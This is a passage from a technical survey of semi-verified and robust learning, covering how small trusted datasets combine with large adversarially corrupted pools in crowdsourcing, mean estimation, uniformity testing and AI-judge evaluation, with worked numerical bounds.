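The full algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to N if the learner can look up any group's ratings in constant time. To find an optimistic pattern, the learner can examine a random sample of the other items instead of all of them, since the sample shows which pattern fixes a large share of them. Until it is ready to fill in the answers, it needs to find patterns only for groups that contain items it is checking.

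The number of trusted items doesn't depend on N either, but it quadruples each time r increases by one. Meister and Valiant also give a covering argument that needs far fewer trusted items. It uses the set of all assignments of values to the N items that obey the rules. No group of r items shows all 2^r patterns of values across these assignments. David Haussler proved in 1995 that, for any such set, a list of at most e(r + 1)(2e/ε)^r assignments is enough for every assignment in the set to agree with one on the list on all but εN items. The learner makes such a list with ε/2 in place of ε and picks the assignment on it that agrees with the most trusted values. For r = 4 and ε = 0.05, the list has up to 30 billion assignments, but the number of trusted items again grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

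| | Step-by-step algorithm | Covering argument |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted items (order) | 2^(2r)·ln(1/δ)/ε* | (r·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε |
| For r = 4, ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 | 24,000 | 330 |
| For r = 10, same ε and δ | 97 million | 690 |
| Running time | proportional to N | at least N^r |

\* Apart from further logarithmic factors. The numerical rows also leave out constant factors.

There are only N items to check, so the step-by-step algorithm is pointless for r = 4 unless N is well above 24,000. The covering argument could help with a few thousand items, but for 100,000 items it would take at least 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. Meister and Valiant left open whether one method could run in near-linear time and also need a number of trusted items that grows only polynomially in r.

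### The price in reviewers

The low threshold requires an enormous amount of untrusted data. The learner may need the rules for any group of r items, so many reviewers must have rated each group, which takes about N^r reviewers. With 1,000 items there are 41 billion groups of four, so even one reviewer per group would require about five times as many reviewers as there are people alive.

If reviewers rate more items than the threshold requires, the learner can ignore the larger groups. At α = 0.1 and p = 0, groups of four are enough, so the number of reviewers needed grows as N⁴ even if each rates ten items. The 2018 version of *A Data Prism* gives this exponent as 1 + ⌊log(1/α)⌋, where the logarithm has base 2 − 2p and the brackets mean rounding down.

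By contrast, Steinhardt and colleagues' crowdsourcing scheme needs only about as many raters as items, but each rater must judge on the order of 1/(α³ε⁴) items when the share of good items is fixed. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 160 million items per rater, ignoring constant factors, though Steinhardt and colleagues thought this bound could probably be improved. Meister and Valiant's scheme needs only four ratings per rater at the same α.

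The learner needs far fewer reviewers if it can choose which items each reviewer rates and the dishonest reviewers' answers about one group don't depend on which other groups it asks about. Meister and Valiant's algorithm consults only a number of groups proportional to N, so it then needs a number of reviewers that is only near-linear in N. If the learner collects the ratings before it knows the trusted values, it must prepare for every possible result of the checks. The number of reviewers per item then grows exponentially with 1/α and 1/ε, but still not with N.

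This weaker adversary suits the market-research example, because the non-students have no reason to react to the survey's design. It doesn't suit a group of fraudsters who can see which questions the researchers ask.

Fewer groups may also be enough if the learner follows chains of implications, where A fixes B, B fixes C, and so on. For pairs, Meister and Valiant report that about N^(3/2) randomly chosen pairs would be enough, instead of all N²/2. They doubted that any efficient algorithm could use fewer than about N^(r/2) groups. For related puzzles, *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold* (2023) later gave an efficient way to find a hidden assignment from about N^(r/2) rules. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold*, use fewer rules but more computing time. But both methods rely on chance to determine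 which patterns the rules allow. In *A Data Prism* an adversary influences that choice, so the question remains open there.

### When the learner can test the workers

A learner needs fewer people if it can question the same workers repeatedly. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) studied a crowd that labels examples for training a classifier. The goal is a classifier that also works on new examples, rather than correct values for a fixed list. They assumed that a share α of the workers never makes a mistake, and let the learner put a few questions to an expert. The learner removes any worker who contradicts the expert. Perfect workers are never removed, so their share rises until they form a majority. The learner needs at most 2/α answers from the expert.

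Zeng and Shen drop the assumption of perfect workers and let honest workers mislabel any example with probability up to η, as long as η is below α/16. They also make no assumption about how the examples are distributed, whereas most algorithms for list-decodable learning need one, such as that the data is Gaussian. They do assume that the examples themselves are genuine, that some rule in the chosen class labels them all correctly, and that an efficient algorithm could learn the rule from clean labels.

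The learner can ask their expert, the trusted oracle, about any example, but does so only when the crowd is too divided. Even if all the dishonest workers agree on a wrong label, and the honest workers who make a mistake join them, the wrong label gets an expected share of at most

1 − α + ηα = 1 − (1 − η)α.

With α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, at most 80.2% of the workers can be wrong, so any larger majority must be right. The learner sees only a sample of workers, so it leaves a margin and accepts the majority's label when at least about 95% agree. Otherwise it asks the oracle for the correct label and excludes everyone who gave a wrong answer. This removes at least 2.5% of all workers, while honest workers who made a mistake are only about 0.2% of all workers. The honest share therefore rises from 20% to at least 20.3%, and the learner starts again with the remaining workers.

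If the dishonest workers give wrong labels, the oracle exposes many of them, so they have to give correct labels to stay. The learner stops excluding workers once the honest share reaches 70%, because a majority vote among enough workers is then reliable. Repeating the calculation shows that about 40 oracle labels are enough in this example, however many examples the crowd has to label.

In general, the number of oracle labels is of order T, where T = ln((α − αη)/(α − η))/ln(1/(1 − η)), which is roughly 1/α for the small values of α and η considered here. The number of labels from the crowd is of order

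(d·T/(εα²))·log(1/δ),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. For linear rules through the origin, it equals the number of features. Learning from clean labels already takes about d/ε of them, so when ε is small enough, the dishonest majority multiplies the cost by a factor that depends on α and η but not on d or ε. That factor is of order 1/α³, or 125 for α = 0.2 before constants and logarithms.

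Zeng and Shen reduce the number of crowd labels further by asking workers to compare examples. A junior doctor may find it easier to say which of two patients is more seriously ill than to decide whether either needs intensive care. Once the comparisons have put the patients in order, the learner needs labels only to find the point where the answer changes. Each labelled case halves the range left to search, so about 20 cases are enough for a million patients, with several workers judging each case. The number of crowd labels grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, but the number of comparisons still grows roughly as d/ε, so the method saves money only if comparisons are cheaper than labels. The oracle also has to settle some comparisons, because most of the workers making them may be dishonest too.

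## How many trusted and untrusted examples does a given accuracy cost?

With enough reviewers and trusted items, a learner can make the share of wrong yes-or-no answers arbitrarily small. When list methods estimate a mean, however, their final error can't be smaller than the best candidate's. For a list of about 1/α candidates, the best candidate's error is of order 1/√α under bounded variance and √ln(1/α) for Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction. A larger untrusted pool doesn't lower either figure. Higher accuracy requires a longer list, which requires more trusted and untrusted data.

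### Why a short list is inaccurate

For Gaussian data, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that even a list whose length is a fixed power of 1/α can't achieve error below that order. Chen and colleagues give a version of the construction that also works for longer lists.

Suppose α = 0.1 and half of the pool forms a standard Gaussian cloud centred at the origin. An honest cloud centred 1 unit away, holding a tenth of the pool, could be almost entirely hidden inside the larger cloud. The honest cloud is denser than the larger one only in its far tail, where the excess comes to about 0.46% of the pool. If the pool contains that many extra points there, the honest cloud could plausibly be centred 1 unit away in that direction. The adversary can use the other half of the pool to add these points in 107 perpendicular directions.

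Any of the 107 centres could be the true mean, and the pool doesn't show which. The centres are 1.41 units apart, so no entry in a list can be within 0.5 of two of them. A list that guarantees an error of at most 0.5 therefore needs at least 107 entries. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.75 takes at least 24 entries, so 20 are too few.

It is enough for every two directions to be more than 60° apart, so they don't have to be perpendicular. The number of directions that can be this far apart grows exponentially with the dimension, so the adversary needs only a number of dimensions roughly proportional to the logarithm of the list's length.

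### When the learner doesn't know the variance

In this construction every plausible centre uses up some of the pool, because a cloud with variance 1 in every direction always sticks out a little. Charikar and colleagues consider a learner who knows only that the variance is at most 1, which makes the adversary's task much easier.

Suppose the whole pool is a standard Gaussian cloud centred at the origin. A narrower cloud can fit entirely inside it off-centre. For α = 0.1, the honest cloud's centre can be up to 1.27 units from the origin in any direction, provided the cloud is narrower along that direction. At 1.27 units, its standard deviation in that direction is 0.55 instead of 1. Every point within 1.27 units of the origin is then a possible mean, and the adversary has used no extra points.

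In d dimensions, a ball of that radius has room for at least 2^d well-separated points. Charikar and colleagues conclude that any list of 2^(d−1) candidates misses the true mean by at least 0.32 with probability at least one half. The conversion from trusted examples to lists turns this into a limit for semi-verified learning. To get an error below

¼·ln(1/α)/√(1 + ln(1/α))

with probability at least one half, a learner needs at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) trusted examples.

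For α = 0.1, the error threshold is 0.32 and the bound requires about 0.3d trusted examples, which is 300 for d = 1,000 and 301,000 for d = 1,000,000. The average of the trusted examples alone reaches an error of 0.32 with about 10d examples, so at that error even an unlimited pool of untrusted examples can reduce the number of trusted examples needed by a factor of at most about 33. The bound doesn't apply to larger errors, so it is consistent with the earlier example, where two trusted examples were enough for an error of 15 in any dimension.

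The bound is weaker if the honest data vary a lot in only a few directions. If the limit on the standard deviation is at least σ in just j directions, getting the error below 0.32σ requires at least (j − 2)/log₂(1/α) trusted examples, however large d is.

### A longer list for known variance

If the learner knows that the variance is exactly 1 in every direction, a list can be as accurate as it likes. Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that a list of length

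L = exp(C·ln²(1/α)/ε²)

is enough to include a candidate within ε of the true mean, for some constant C that they don't specify. They also proved that no list can be much shorter, in the sense that the same formula with a smaller constant gives a lower limit. The length doesn't depend on the dimension. Before this result, nobody knew whether any list with that property existed.

The construction with the half-pool cloud gives explicit lower limits, here for α = 0.1:

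| Error ε | Shortest possible list, at least | L with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 24 | 12,000 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 1.6 billion |
| 0.2 | about 900,000 | about 4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 0.1 | about 2 × 10¹⁷ | about 10²³⁰ |

The last column is only a guide, because C could be larger or smaller than 1.

Knowing the variance is a strong assumption. A learner who knows the full covariance, meaning the variances and the correlations between coordinates, can rescale the data to make every variance 1. But a trusted set with fewer examples than dimensions doesn't vary in some directions, so the learner can't get the covariance from it and would need another source.

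### The proof by regions of greatest density

Earlier proofs relied on finding a subset of the pool that shares some points with the honest data, typically about a fraction α of them. Such an overlap can't locate the mean precisely. In a Gaussian cloud, for example, the 10% of points farthest out in one direction have a mean 1.75 standard deviations from the centre, and a method that relies on overlap can't distinguish them from the whole cloud.

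Chen and colleagues instead extend the argument that limited the short list to 2/α entries to plausible centres that need to be only ε apart. Let q_i be the share of cloud i that falls in the region where it is denser than any other centre's cloud. As before, that region must contain at least a fraction α·q_i of the pool, so the q_i add up to at most 1/α.

Each q_i was at least one half when the centres were widely spaced, but when they are close together, a region may contain only a tiny part of its cloud. The proof must show that these tiny shares still add up to more than 1/α if the list is too long.

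The learner first uses a short list to divide the problem into balls of radius 10√ln(1/α), and moves the origin to the middle of each ball in turn. Let x be a random point from a standard Gaussian centred at the origin, and let p_i be the probability that ⟨x, μ_i⟩ is larger than the inner product of x with any other centre. These probabilities add up to 1. A short calculation shows that region i, measured from its own centre, contains every x for which ⟨x, μ_i⟩ is the largest, together with every point within ε/2 of such an x.

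That extra margin matters because of the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which gives the least probability a set can gain when it is extended by a fixed distance. This minimum gain is proportionally larger for rarer sets. An extension of 0.25 multiplies a probability of one in a million by at least 3.3, and one in a billion by at least 4.5. In general, extending a set of small probability p by ε/2 multiplies its probability by at least roughly e^(cε√ln(1/p)), for some constant c.

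Suppose there are ℓ centres, all equally likely to win, so that each p_i is 1/ℓ. The q_i then add up to at least e^(cε√ln ℓ). Since the sum can't exceed 1/α,

cε√ln ℓ ≤ ln(1/α), and so ln ℓ ≤ ln²(1/α)/(c²ε²).

This is the formula for L.

But the centres may not be equally likely to win. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a few likely centres would account for nearly all the total, and those gain little from the margin. Sudakov's inequality, a lower bound on the average maximum of many Gaussian quantities, implies that the probabilities in a long list must be fairly spread out. If ℓ centres are at least ε apart, the winning inner product is on average at least of order ε√ln ℓ. With halving probabilities, its average would stay below a fixed multiple of the ball's radius, however many centres there were.

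Applying this argument once to a whole ball gives an exponent of order ln⁴(1/α)/ε⁶. Chen and colleagues reduce this to ln²(1/α)/ε² by repeatedly halving the radius and counting how many smaller balls are needed to cover the centres in each larger one. The smallest balls contribute most of the total.

### The cost in trusted examples

The pairwise test then picks a candidate from the long list. Chen and colleagues show that order (ln L)/ε² trusted examples are enough for an error of ε with 99% probability, whatever the dimension d. Averaging the trusted examples alone takes about d/ε² of them, so the pool saves trusted examples only when d is larger than ln L.

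With all constants set to 1 and α = 0.1, the figures are:

| Error ε | ln L | Trusted examples with the pool | Trusted examples alone | Pool saves trusted data above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 85 | 4d | d ≈ 21 |
| 0.1 | 530 | 53,000 | 100d | d ≈ 530 |

In a million dimensions, the pool would reduce the number of trusted examples needed for an error of 0.5 from four million to 85. But halving ε quadruples both ln L and 1/ε², so it multiplies the number needed with the pool by 16, compared with 4 without it. In any given dimension, averaging the trusted examples alone therefore needs no more of them than using the pool once ε falls to about ln(1/α)/√d, which is 0.07 for a thousand dimensions and α = 0.1. The honest fraction α matters less, since reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 only quadruples the number of trusted examples needed with the pool.

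Setting the constants to 1 makes the pool look more useful than the proofs guarantee. The explicit version of the pairwise test guarantees only that the final error is at most five times the best candidate's. For a final error of 0.5, the list would therefore need a candidate with error at most 0.1, which makes L about 10²³⁰ even with C = 1. The test would then require about 107,000 trusted examples, so the pool would save trusted data only above about 27,000 dimensions.

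A better test could improve these constants but not how the requirement grows. In the construction with the half-pool cloud, the pool looks the same whichever centre is the true mean, so only the trusted examples can identify it. Picking one of M equally likely centres takes about ln M units of information, and each trusted example supplies at most 2ε² units. For α = 0.1 and 99% confidence, this means at least about 8 trusted examples for ε = 0.5 and about 1,900 for ε = 0.1, given enough dimensions. Since ln M is of the same order as ln L, the number of trusted examples in Chen and colleagues' result is the best possible up to a constant factor when d is large.

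### The cost in untrusted examples

The saving in trusted data requires an impossibly large pool. The algorithm's guarantee applies when the pool has at least

d^(C·ln L) + e^L

examples, where C is again an unspecified constant. With ε = 0.5, α = 0.1 and C = 1, the first term is about 10²⁸ for 21 dimensions, where the pool only begins to pay. For a thousand dimensions it is about 10⁶⁴. The second term doesn't depend on the dimension, but with L at 1.6 billion it is a number with about 700 million digits. Chen and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully polynomial when α and ε are constants. That is correct, because d then appears only with a fixed exponent, but it doesn't make the algorithm usable at these values.

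The first term comes from the algorithm's use of high moments, which are averages of products of many coordinates. Inside each ball, the algorithm looks for a subspace that nearly contains the true mean. To do this, it removes pool examples that distort the moments, then finds the directions in which the remaining data still differ from a standard Gaussian. In the published version, the moments go up to degree 200·ln²(1/α)/ε², or about 4,200 in this example. The algorithm then searches a fine grid in the subspace for centres around which some weighted share α of the pool has nearly Gaussian moments. If enough moments match, each region contains about the same share of points as it would under a Gaussian, so the argument by regions bounds the number of centres that can pass.

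Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that an algorithm that uses only the pool's means and variances can't improve on an error of about 1/√α, even for Gaussian data. Their algorithm uses higher moments, whose degree is set by a whole number j. It reaches an error of about α^(−1/(2j)), but the pool it needs grows as d^O(j), where O(j) means at most a constant times j. When one example in 10,000 is honest (α = 1/10,000), the error is about 100 for j = 1, 10 for j = 2 and 4.6 for j = 3, ignoring logarithmic factors.

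They also give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this requirement. The evidence is a lower bound for *statistical query* algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages of chosen functions. It suggests that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d/α can reduce the error to order √ln(1/α), or even to a fixed power of ln(1/α). It is not a proof, because an algorithm could use individual examples in some other way.

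The table compares the methods at a fixed probability of success and omits constant factors. L is the length of the high-accuracy list. The honest data are Gaussian with known variance 1, except in the second row, where they only need to have bounded variance.

| Method | Trusted examples | Untrusted examples | Error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted average | d/ε² | none | ε | d²/ε² |
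| Short list, Charikar and colleagues | a few | d/α | √(ln(2/α)/α) | polynomial in d and the pool's size |
| Short list with higher moments, Diakonikolas and colleagues | a few, for fixed j | d^O(j), times a power of 1/α | α^(−1/(2j))* | (dj/α)^O(j) |
| Most accurate short list, a 2022 algorithm that Chen and colleagues use as their first step | a few | d^O(ln(1/α)) | √ln(1/α) | (d·ln(1/α))^O(ln(1/α)) |
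| Long list without regard to computing time, Chen and colleagues | (ln L)/ε² | unlimited | ε | not bounded |
| Long list by algorithm, Chen and colleagues | (ln L)/ε² | d^O(ln L) + e^L | ε | d^O(ln L) + exp(exp(ln L))* |

\* Apart from further logarithmic factors, which in the last row apply to ln L.

Only the method in the second row uses the pool and needs a realistic number of examples in high dimensions, but its error is the largest in the table when α is small.

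### Rates that are still unknown

The pool probably doesn't need to be as large as the algorithm's guarantee requires, but nobody has established how large it must be. Even if someone labelled every honest example, the learner would need about d/ε² of them. For a thousand dimensions, ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that means a pool of about 40,000, while the theorem requires 10⁶⁴ or more. Chen and colleagues also outline a slower search that would work once the pool is large enough to measure the share of points in every region bounded by up to L flat surfaces. By standard sampling theory, the pool size needed for this would grow linearly with d and as a power of L. With L at 1.6 billion, even d·L is 1.6 trillion for a thousand dimensions.

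The rate is also uncertain when the learner doesn't know the covariance. For α = 0.1 and an error of 0.32, the number of trusted examples needed lies between the lower bound of 0.3d and the 10d that are enough without any pool.

*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* treats semi-verified learning as a special case of a problem in which each example has its own known probability of being corrupted. For Gaussian means in d dimensions, its upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d. The method behind the upper bound discards all examples above some corruption rate. In the semi-verified case, it therefore discards the untrusted pool, and its error grows with d. Methods that use short lists already avoid that growth, so the upper bound can't be the best possible in this case. As of late 2026, the best error for a given number of trusted examples and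 a pool of limited size still appears to be unknown.

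## When does the untrusted data add nothing, and does it help to choose what to verify?

Suppose p\* is a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, and half of the pool consists of its tosses. The adversary fills the other half with tosses of a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The pool has as many heads as tails, just as it would if both coins were fair or if the two coins were swapped. Even an unlimited pool can't show which way p\* is biased, so the learner can only find out from trusted tosses.

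A smaller honest fraction makes this easier for the adversary. At α = 0.1, the adversary can hide an honest coin that lands heads 55% of the time by using a false coin that lands heads 49.4% of the time.

More generally, let h be the share of heads in the pool. The false examples could be all heads or all tails, so the honest coin's probability of heads can be anything between (h − 1 + α)/α and h/α. If h lies between α and 1 − α, the pool doesn't rule out any probability from 0 to 1. In the caregivers' survey, 42.8% of all records reported a hospital visit and about 47% of the records were valid. From these numbers alone, the share of valid records that reported a visit could be anything up to 91%.

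List methods don't help either. Their error is of order 1/√α standard deviations, and a coin's standard deviation is at most 0.5. At α = 0.1 that is about 1.6, more than the whole range of possible answers.

### Testing for uniformity

Estimating a coin's bias without a pool takes little trusted data, but some other questions need much more. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, study how to test whether p\* is uniform over N possible outcomes or at least ε away from uniform in total variation distance. A test for this can also check whether p\* matches any other fully specified distribution.

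With clean data, the learner counts pairs of examples that have the same outcome. Two examples match with probability 1/N if p\* is uniform, and with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/N if p\* is ε away from uniform. *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* (Paninski, 2008) showed that detecting the difference takes order √N/ε² examples. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proved that counting matching pairs achieves this rate.

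Black and Ye show that an untrusted pool can't reduce the number of trusted examples needed to test whether p\* is uniform. Suppose half of the pool is honest, and consider two cases. In the first, p\* and the false data are both uniform. In the second, p\* makes a randomly chosen half of the outcomes more likely than uniform by a factor of 1 + 2ε and the rest less likely by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while the false data do the reverse. The pool is exactly uniform in both cases, so the learner could have produced it with a random number generator. The learner must therefore tell the cases apart using trusted examples alone, which takes order √N/ε² of them however large the pool is. For 37 yes-or-no questions (N = 2³⁷) and ε = 0.1, that is about 37 million trusted examples, ignoring constants.

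The untrusted data may not help even when most of it is honest, because the adversary can cancel the differences in p\* whenever the honest fraction α is at most 1/(1 + 2ε), which is about 83% for ε = 0.1.

Deciding whether a distribution is uniform takes millions of examples, while a few thousand can select among a million distributions, because "not uniform" covers so many candidates. It includes a different distribution for every way of choosing half of the N outcomes, and the logarithm of the number of choices is about as large as N.

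### When the learner knows each example's corruption rate

A learner may know that some pool examples are more reliable than others, for example that responses to flyers in childcare centres are more reliable than responses to an online advert. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* studies the case where each example has a known probability of being false. That probability is zero for a trusted example and 1 − α for an ordinary pool example.

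Suppose all the data lie in a ball of radius R and the learner wants the mean. The smallest expected squared error that any method can guarantee is of order

R² · min over t of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is now the number of examples whose corruption probability is at most t. The learner can reach this by choosing the best threshold t, discarding everything above it and averaging the rest. The term 1/N(t) is the sampling error of that average. The term t² is the damage the false examples can do, since a share t of the data can shift an average by at most 2tR.

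With 100 trusted points alone, the formula gives a squared error of 0.01R². Using a billion more examples with a corruption rate of 0.9 would give 0.81R², so the learner should ignore them. If the corruption rate were 0.05, the formula would give 0.0025R², a quarter of the original error. The formula leaves out constant factors, but a direct calculation confirms the improvement. Dividing the average of the billion examples by 0.95 gives an estimate within 0.053R of the true mean, apart from a tiny sampling error, so the squared error is at most about 0.0028R².

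A learner with several sources would compare thresholds:

| Source | Corruption rate | Error/R² using this source and all cleaner ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trusted examples | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 examples | 2% | 0.0005 |
| 1 million examples | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 1 billion examples | 90% | 0.81 |

The best choice here is to keep the first 10,100 examples and throw away more than a billion.

In general, an untrusted pool with corruption rate t can improve on k trusted examples only if t is below about 1/√k. The limit is about 10% with 100 trusted examples and about 1% with 10,000, so a learner with more trusted data needs a cleaner pool to benefit from it.

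The proof that no method can do better uses the coin again. Suppose p\* puts all its probability on two opposite points of the ball, with probability 1/2 + δ on one and 1/2 − δ on the other. If an example's corruption probability is at least 2δ/(1 + 2δ), the adversary can turn it into a fair toss by choosing the less likely point often enough. Such an example contains no information about which point is more likely, so the learner needs about 1/δ² cleaner examples to find out. At a corruption rate of 0.9, the adversary can do this for every possible δ, so even a billion such examples would not help the learner here.

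As an alternative to a sharp threshold, the paper derives weights that fall steadily as the corruption rate rises and reach zero at some point. In simulations with 10,000 examples, these weights did slightly better than the threshold for bounded data, though they can't improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. The upper bounds still hold, up to constants, if the learner knows the corruption rates only to within a constant factor.

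### Why Gaussian means are different

This result is consistent with the earlier example, in which a pool that was 90% false let the learner use thousands fewer trusted examples, because the two cases assume different things about honest data. In a million dimensions, a Gaussian example with variance 1 in every direction is typically about 1,000 units from its mean. A learner who knew only that the data lay in a ball of that radius would have to allow for honest examples on opposite sides of the ball, 2,000 units apart. The adversary's fair coin relies on that possibility, which a learner can rule out if it knows that honest examples vary by only about 1 unit in any given direction.

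The pool's usefulness also depends on the dimension. Suppose an adversary may replace a share η of an unlimited Gaussian sample. The adversary can then make two Gaussians produce the same pool if their total variation distance is at most 2η. Their means can be up to 4.65 standard deviations apart for η = 0.49, and about 7.4 for η = 0.4999. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) includes a lower bound on this gap that grows only as the square root of ln(1/(1 − 2η)), so it rises slowly until η is extremely close to one half.

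A learner who picks any mean consistent with the pool is therefore off by at most 4.65 when η = 0.49, in any number of dimensions. This bound is useless in one dimension, where a single trusted example is typically off by 1, but in a million dimensions a learner would have to average about 46,000 trusted examples to match it.

For Gaussian data with known unequal corruption rates, the threshold rule guarantees a squared error of order d/N(t) + t² at the best t. The proof of the lower bound shows why there is a gap of √d between that bound and this guarantee. In the proof, j coordinates of the mean are each either δ or −δ, and the adversary tries to hide their signs. To hide all of them in one example, it needs a corruption rate of roughly jδ. For the cleaner examples to leave the signs uncertain, δ must also be at most about 1/√N(t). With the largest δ that meets both conditions, the learner's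 squared error is about jδ², which is the smaller of j/N(t) and t²/j. Increasing j raises the first quantity and lowers the second. The proof takes j = √d, so each is a factor of √d smaller than the corresponding term in the upper bound.

Short lists beat the upper bound in semi-verified learning, but that bound is correct when all examples have the same small corruption rate. Neither bound is therefore right for every pattern of rates, and the authors expect a complete answer to need a new measure of how corrupted a dataset is.

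### Letting the learner choose what to check

A trusted set usually exists because somebody checked some examples, and that person could have checked different ones. Black and Ye let the learner draw examples from the pool and pay an expert to say whether a particular one came from p\*. They call each check a *verification query*. In one case they describe, a researcher studying incomes in a small minority group can sample the general population but has to ask each person whether they belong to the group, which takes time and intrudes on their privacy.

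Checking random examples gives the learner an ordinary trusted set and takes about 1/α checks for each honest example found. Checking selected examples can take far fewer. Zeng and Shen's crowdsourcing method, for instance, uses its expert only when the workers disagree.

In uniformity testing, the useful examples are those whose outcome occurs more than once, and they are rare. The test needs √N/ε² clean examples, and if the distribution is uniform, these contain about 1/(2ε⁴) matching pairs, whatever N is. For 37 yes-or-no questions and ε = 0.1, that is about 5,000 pairs among 37 million examples. The learner can find the matches itself, so it needs the expert only to check which of them pair two honest examples.

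The adversary can respond by producing false matches. Suppose the pool has 74 million examples, half of them honest, and the adversary draws its half from a set of 740 million outcomes. The false examples produce about 925,000 matching pairs, compared with 5,000 from the honest ones. The learner would have to check nearly 200 matches to find one honest pair.

A larger pool reduces this problem, because honest matches grow with the square of the pool's size, while false matches grow only in proportion to it. With 1.37 billion examples, there are about 1.7 million honest matches. If the adversary again uses ten times as many outcomes as there are examples, it produces about 17 million false matches, so roughly one match in eleven is honest.

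The adversary could create more matches by using fewer outcomes, but those outcomes would then appear often enough for the learner to notice. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Use part of the pool to find outcomes that occur often. Split each of these into several artificial outcomes, and assign every later occurrence to one of them at random. This breaks up most of the false matches. Splitting the uniform distribution in the same way keeps its distance from p\* unchanged.
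2. Find the matching pairs in the rest of the pool and have a random selection of them checked.
3. Have some random single examples checked to estimate how many pool examples are honest, because a larger honest share also produces more honest matches.
4. Report that p\* is not uniform if there are too many honest matches for that number of honest examples.

For a pool of n examples, the number of checks is of order N/(nε⁴α²) when n is between about √N/(ε²α) and about N. The table covers the case of 37 yes-or-no questions, ε = 0.1 and α = 1/2, and leaves out constant factors.

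| Pool examples | Checks |
|---|---|
| 74 million | 74 million |
| 1.4 billion | 4 million |
| 137 billion | 40,000 |
| 27 trillion | 200\* |

\* Apart from logarithmic factors.

With the smallest pool, the learner has to check every example in it. A pool about 1,900 times as large reduces the number of checks by the same factor. In semi-verified learning, where the learner can't choose its trusted examples, it would still need about 37 million of them for every pool in the table.

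The last row uses a different method. Its pool has enough examples of each outcome for the learner to measure that outcome's frequency accurately. The learner then picks outcomes at random and checks a few examples of each to find how much of that frequency comes from p\*.

Black and Ye also prove that no algorithm can use fewer checks, up to a constant factor, when n is at most N/100. In their proof, the adversary puts most of its examples on about n outcomes, where p\* is the same whether or not it is uniform overall. Only about one match in N/n falls on an outcome that matters, and the learner cannot tell which ones do. If the learner were given the pool's exact distribution, it could identify the outcomes the adversary uses most. With α and ε fixed, it would then need only about √N pool examples and a number of checks that grows with a power of ln N.

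The algorithm still works against an adversary who sees the honest sample and then replaces some of it, but it may need up to ln N times as many checks. A related algorithm tests whether two target distributions are the same when each has its own pool. Doubling both pools cuts the number of checks this algorithm needs to a quarter.

### Why a coin gains nothing

Choosing which tosses to check gives no such saving for the coin. Suppose half of the pool is honest, and the learner asks the expert about a toss that landed heads. If both coins are fair, the toss is honest with probability 1/2. If the honest coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε and the false one with probability 1/2 − ε, the toss is honest with probability 1/2 + ε. Each check is therefore like tossing a coin that is either fair or slightly biased, and the learner needs order 1/ε² checks to tell which. Checking tails gives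 the same information, because the probability in the second case is then 1/2 − ε.

With only two outcomes, there are no rare, informative examples to look for. Black and Ye prove that any method needs order 1/(ε²α) checks, the same order as checking at random. For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, that is about 4,000 checks, compared with 400 examples from a ready-made trusted set, again ignoring constants. Black and Ye do not settle whether choosing what to check helps with estimating means in high dimensions or learning prediction rules.

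This limit assumes an adversary. Untrusted data with natural errors can help to estimate a single percentage, though sometimes only a little. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies the use of one AI model to grade another. To estimate how often the graded model is right, the learner has a few answers marked by experts and any number marked by the judge model. The learner uses the experts' marks to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts it. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, unlimited judge marks reduce the number of expert marks needed by at most a fraction ρ².

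Suppose the judge and the model it grades each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 18% of questions, and the judge is wrong half of those times. Here ρ² is about 0.39, so the learner needs 61 expert marks instead of 100. Dorner and his co-authors prove that the saving cannot exceed half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. In their experiments, larger savings occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

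Without any expert marks, the judge's marks can even rank a worse model above a better one. If the judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect model agrees with it on 80% of them. A model that is right on the questions the judge gets right, and on half of the rest, agrees with the judge on 90% and so scores higher.

The learner can also choose which examples the experts label. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), a model predicts every missing label, and the learner mostly asks for labels where the model is unsure. Unlike in Black and Ye's setting, the examples are genuine and only their labels are missing. To avoid bias, the learner gives more weight to labels it was unlikely to request, so a label with a 1% chance of being requested counts 100 times.

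These weights are dangerous when the model is confident and wrong, because one surprising label can then change the whole estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor uncertainty scores can cause noisy estimates and wide confidence intervals, and demonstrates this with a model trained on a small dataset. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this problem by learning from the data how the probability of labeling an example should depend on the model's uncertainty. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, extend the approach to quantities averaged over pairs or larger groups of examples, which include the share of matching pairs in a uniformity test.

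## What goes wrong if the trusted set is flawed or misses the attack?

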